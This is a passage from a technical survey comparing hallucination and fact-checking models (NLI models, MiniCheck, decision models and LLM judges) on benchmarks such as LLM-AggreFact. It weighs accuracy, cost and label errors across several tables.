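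A judge that gives only a label also has no threshold to adjust, so an evaluator who wants fewer false alarms has to change its prompt or ask it for a confidence score. With a model that outputs an entailment probability, the evaluator can adjust the threshold instead, but moderate changes have little effect because most trained checkers give scores near 0 or 1.

An NLI model with fixed weights gives practically the same score every time it runs on the same input. A language model can give different verdicts on the same claim because it usually picks its words partly at random. A provider can also change or withdraw a language model that an evaluator relies on. *Verifying the Verifiers* reports that two language model judges, o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, gave the same verdict on 85.3% of clear claims and 69.2% of ambiguous ones, but it doesn't measure how often a judge's verdict changes when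 the same check is repeated.

Some benchmarks use several judges for this reason. *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) describes Google DeepMind's FACTS Grounding, which tests long answers based on documents of up to 32,000 tokens. Its scores combine the verdicts of Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Using three judges makes the scores less dependent on any one model, but costs about three times as much as using one.

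### The same claims for every kind of checker

The MiniCheck paper also introduced LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark of claims that people labelled as supported or unsupported by a document. It originally combined ten datasets covering news and dialogue summaries, answers from search engines and language models, and claims from Wikipedia. The next table gives average balanced accuracy with a fixed threshold, and the cost of checking the roughly 13,000 test claims at 2024 prices.

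| Checker | Kind | Parameters | Balanced accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 trained on several NLI datasets | General NLI | 11 billion | 61.0% | $7.39 |
| Flan-T5 trained on ANLI | General NLI | 770 million | 61.4% | $0.24 |
| SummaC zero-shot | General NLI, by sentence | 60 million | 67.9% | $0.85 |
| AlignScore | Trained checker | 355 million | 70.4% | $0.20 |
| MiniCheck | Trained checker | 770 million | 74.7% | $0.24 |
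| GPT-3.5 | Language model | Not given | 69.6% | $4.75 |
| Claude 3 Opus | Language model | Not given | 74.1% | $165 |
| GPT-4 | Language model | Not given | 75.3% | $107 |

The fairest comparison is between MiniCheck and the Flan-T5 model trained on ANLI. Both start from the same language model and cost the same to run, so MiniCheck's 13.3-point advantage comes from its training data. It also used fewer examples, 35,000 compared with 163,000. The larger general NLI model, with 11 billion parameters, did no better than the small one.

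MiniCheck came within a point of GPT-4's accuracy for less than 1/400 of the cost. Splitting each claim into single facts helped FENICE, but it raised GPT-4's accuracy by only 0.3 points and doubled its cost. It lowered MiniCheck's accuracy by 1.4 points, perhaps because MiniCheck was already trained to check several facts at once.

### The leaderboard in November 2026

LLM-AggreFact now has 11 datasets and 29,320 test claims. In 2026, several companies released decision models, which answer a fixed question with a probability instead of writing text. By November, decision models held the top five places on the leaderboard. Here they work much like NLI models, since they estimate the probability that one text supports another.

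In *GauntletScore*, Hobbs and Hinson (2026) compare these models with their own system. GauntletScore splits a claim into parts and queries two inexpensive decision models about each part. Unless both assign high confidence that the document supports the claim, it also queries a general-purpose frontier model. It counts evidence against the claim only if two models agree on it. The next table also includes MiniCheck-7B, a larger version of MiniCheck, using the results that *HalluGuard* (2025) reports on the same 11 datasets.

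| System | Parameters | Average | Answers to experts (ExpertQA) | News summaries (AggreFact-CNN) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck-7B | 7 billion | 77.4% | 59.2% | 65.5% |
| nimble-v4 (Bespoke Labs) | 9 billion | 77.8% | 60.1% | 67.8% |
| Jev 1.13.0 (TypeSafe) | Not given | 78.7% | 59.9% | 67.2% |
| Clef (Cloudflare) | 27 billion | 79.0% | 59.0% | 67.3% |
| nimble-v4-max (Bespoke Labs) | 27 billion | 79.5% | 60.4% | 67.6% |
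| GauntletScore | Combines three models | 79.5% | 60.0% | 76.5% |

MiniCheck-7B has 7 billion parameters but scores only about two points below the best systems on this benchmark, including much larger models. Hobbs and Hinson's 95% confidence interval for their own average is also about two points wide. On a sample of 2,992 claims, the frontier model alone scored 79.6% and GauntletScore 80.0%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

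Averages also don't show which kind of error a system makes more often. Used alone, each of GauntletScore's two decision models accepted about 89% of supported claims but caught only about 67% of unsupported ones. The combined system wrongly rejected fewer supported claims than the stricter frontier model but missed more unsupported ones, because it doesn't reject a claim when only one model does.

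GauntletScore beat one of its decision models by 1.66 points on average, and about half of that lead came from AggreFact-CNN, which contains 2% of the benchmark's claims. The benchmark weights each dataset equally, so the 558 news summaries in AggreFact-CNN count as much as the 16,371 claims in RAGTruth.

A high score also doesn't guarantee that a checker will rank systems correctly. Godbole and Jia used the leading checkers of early 2025 to rank the systems whose outputs appear in LLM-AggreFact. On two datasets with six systems each, a 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck put as many as four of the 15 pairs of systems in the wrong order.

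### Where the labels limit the result

Accuracy on ExpertQA has hardly changed since 2024, when GPT-4 scored 59.2%, partly because some of the labels are wrong or debatable. *Verifying the Verifiers* reviewed a balanced sample of 100 ExpertQA claims. At most 29 of the 50 claims that annotators had labeled unsupported clearly deserved that label, and 14 of the 100 were ambiguous.

The labels in AggreFact-CNN look even worse. The sample had 47 supported and 47 unsupported claims, but after the review 62 were supported, 21 unsupported and 12 ambiguous. (The paper's counts add up to one more claim after the review than before.) About 15 claims had moved from unsupported to supported. A perfect checker would accept those 15, agreeing with only 32 of the 47 original "unsupported" labels. It would therefore score about 84% on the original labels, even if it matched them on every ambiguous claim.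 The paper warns against applying its error rates to the full datasets because many unclear claims were filtered out first.

MiniCheck-7B ranked second of nine checkers on the original labels, ahead of o1. On the corrected labels it ranked fifth, with a macro F1 of 81.2 against 85.4 for o1. The correction may favour language models, though, because people reviewed a claim only if at least one of four language models disagreed with its label. If all four models made the same mistake as the annotators, the wrong label stayed, even if MiniCheck-7B was right.

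Other audits suggest the same. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025) re-examined 1,650 labelled summaries by having people review errors suggested by a language model. This raised the number of known errors from 1,627 to 2,131. Under the old labels, a checker would have lost points for finding one of the new errors. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) studied fact-checking with retrieved evidence and traced most of the failures it examined to the annotations. It concludes that a difference of less than five accuracy points may not show which model is better. By that standard, all the entries in the November 2026 table are roughly tied.

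Training overlap is also a problem for some older rankings. Three of the 22 datasets on which Zha and colleagues tested AlignScore also contributed training data. Hobbs and Hinson chose GauntletScore's rules using a separate part of LLM-AggreFact. This is standard practice, but it gives GauntletScore an advantage over systems that have never seen those datasets.

### Harder claims separate the models

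LLM-AggreFact may also be too easy, since *What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?* (2026) found that most of its claims require only finding the right evidence in the document. The most common error there was accepting a claim because its words overlap with the source, the same shortcut McCoy and colleagues found in NLI models in 2019.

The gap between small checkers and large models is wider when claims require more reasoning. *Verifying the Verifiers* adds three datasets of such claims to LLM-AggreFact. HoVer has claims that combine information from several Wikipedia articles, CoverBench includes financial tables and structured data, and SciFact has scientific claims. The table gives macro F1 on the corrected labels.

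| Checker | LLM-AggreFact | SciFact | HoVer | CoverBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 with worked examples | 85.4 | 93.2 | 85.3 | 75.1 |
| MiniCheck-7B | 82.0 | 89.8 | 74.9 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B trained on ANLI | 80.8 | 86.5 | 75.6 | 58.5 |
| The same model with extra multi-step examples | 81.1 | 87.5 | 81.0 | 66.0 |

The extra examples came from linked Wikipedia facts. A language model extracts a fact from one article, asks a question about it, and answers it from another article. It repeats this several times, then writes a claim that depends on all the facts. Removing one supporting article, or changing a detail in the claim, makes the claim unsupported. Training on 25,200 such examples closed about half the gap with o1 on HoVer and less than half on CoverBench.

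On a benchmark in *InFi-Check* (2026), MiniCheck-7B had a balanced accuracy of 68.4%, and the large language model DeepSeek-V3.2 had 89.0%. The gap was smaller on FRANK's news summaries, where they scored 70.8% and 78.2%. Two checkers that *InFi-Check* trained specifically for its benchmark scored above 93% on it, so MiniCheck's low score there reflects its training as well as its size.

Specialist subjects show the same effect. *FISCAL* (2025) trained MiniCheck-7B further on synthetic financial claims, which raised its accuracy on FinDVer, a set of claims about financial documents, from 69.2% to 75.6%. A purpose-built checker can therefore be off-the-shelf, just as an NLI model can, if it was built for a different purpose from the evaluator's.

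FaithBench, a 2024 benchmark, collects summaries on which well-known detectors disagreed, and even the best detectors were right on only about half of them. This selection makes low scores almost inevitable, so FaithBench is useful for comparing checkers on difficult summaries but is a poor guide to their accuracy on ordinary ones.

### What still favours a small model

Cost matters because a typical evaluation requires many checks. *MiniCheck* gives the example of biographies of 110 to 150 words, each containing 26 to 41 facts. Checking every fact against five documents takes 130 to 205 checks per biography, or 1.3 to 2.05 million for 10,000 biographies. At the average costs in the 2024 comparison, the total would be roughly $24 to $38 with MiniCheck and $10,700 to $16,900 with GPT-4.

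Prices have changed since, and the ratio depends on which models are compared. The gap in computation was much narrower for the smaller open language models that Chen and colleagues tested. Hobbs and Hinson cite another 2026 study in which a panel of ten small open models cost about 1/64 as much as a frontier judge and scored about 2.9 points lower in balanced accuracy.

A small model can also run on the evaluator's own computer, which keeps documents private and avoids failures at a provider. An NLI model always returns a score, whereas the frontier model in Hobbs and Hinson's test gave no readable answer for 13 of 2,992 claims.

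A small trained checker has all these advantages too. MiniCheck costs the same to run as a general NLI model of its size and is much more accurate on documents, so price alone is no longer a good reason to choose the NLI model. Vectara, a company that sells search and question-answering software, relies on a trained detector for its public leaderboard of hallucination rates. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, by Tamber, Bao and colleagues, reports that the leaderboard has been running since 2023. It also describes a second evaluation effort, which was started because current detectors have limitations.

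General NLI models are still useful for some jobs that document checkers weren't built for. MiniCheck doesn't separate contradictions from unsupported additions, so an evaluator can't use it to calculate e − c or to let harmless small talk pass. Its developers trained it only on English examples and haven't tested it systematically in other languages. Because its training examples pair a document with a short claim, it may do poorly in the backward direction, where the source is the hypothesis. General NLI data contain pairs of similar length, which suits paraphrases and short answers.

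*RADAR* and work by Sahitaj and colleagues both relied on general NLI models in 2026. Researchers still use these models to group sampled answers by meaning, and also for tasks where a trained checker might do better, as in *FActBench* and *Faithful by Design*.

General NLI data may also be more useful than the older NLI models suggest. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned on ANLI alone had an overall macro F1 of 81.1, practically the same as MiniCheck-7B's 81.2. In the 2024 comparison, a much smaller model trained on ANLI had trailed MiniCheck by 13 points. The newer model also benefited from training on answers and reasoning written by a 405-billion-parameter language model. But the result suggests that a stronger base model can make up for much of what ANLI lacks as training data for checking documents.
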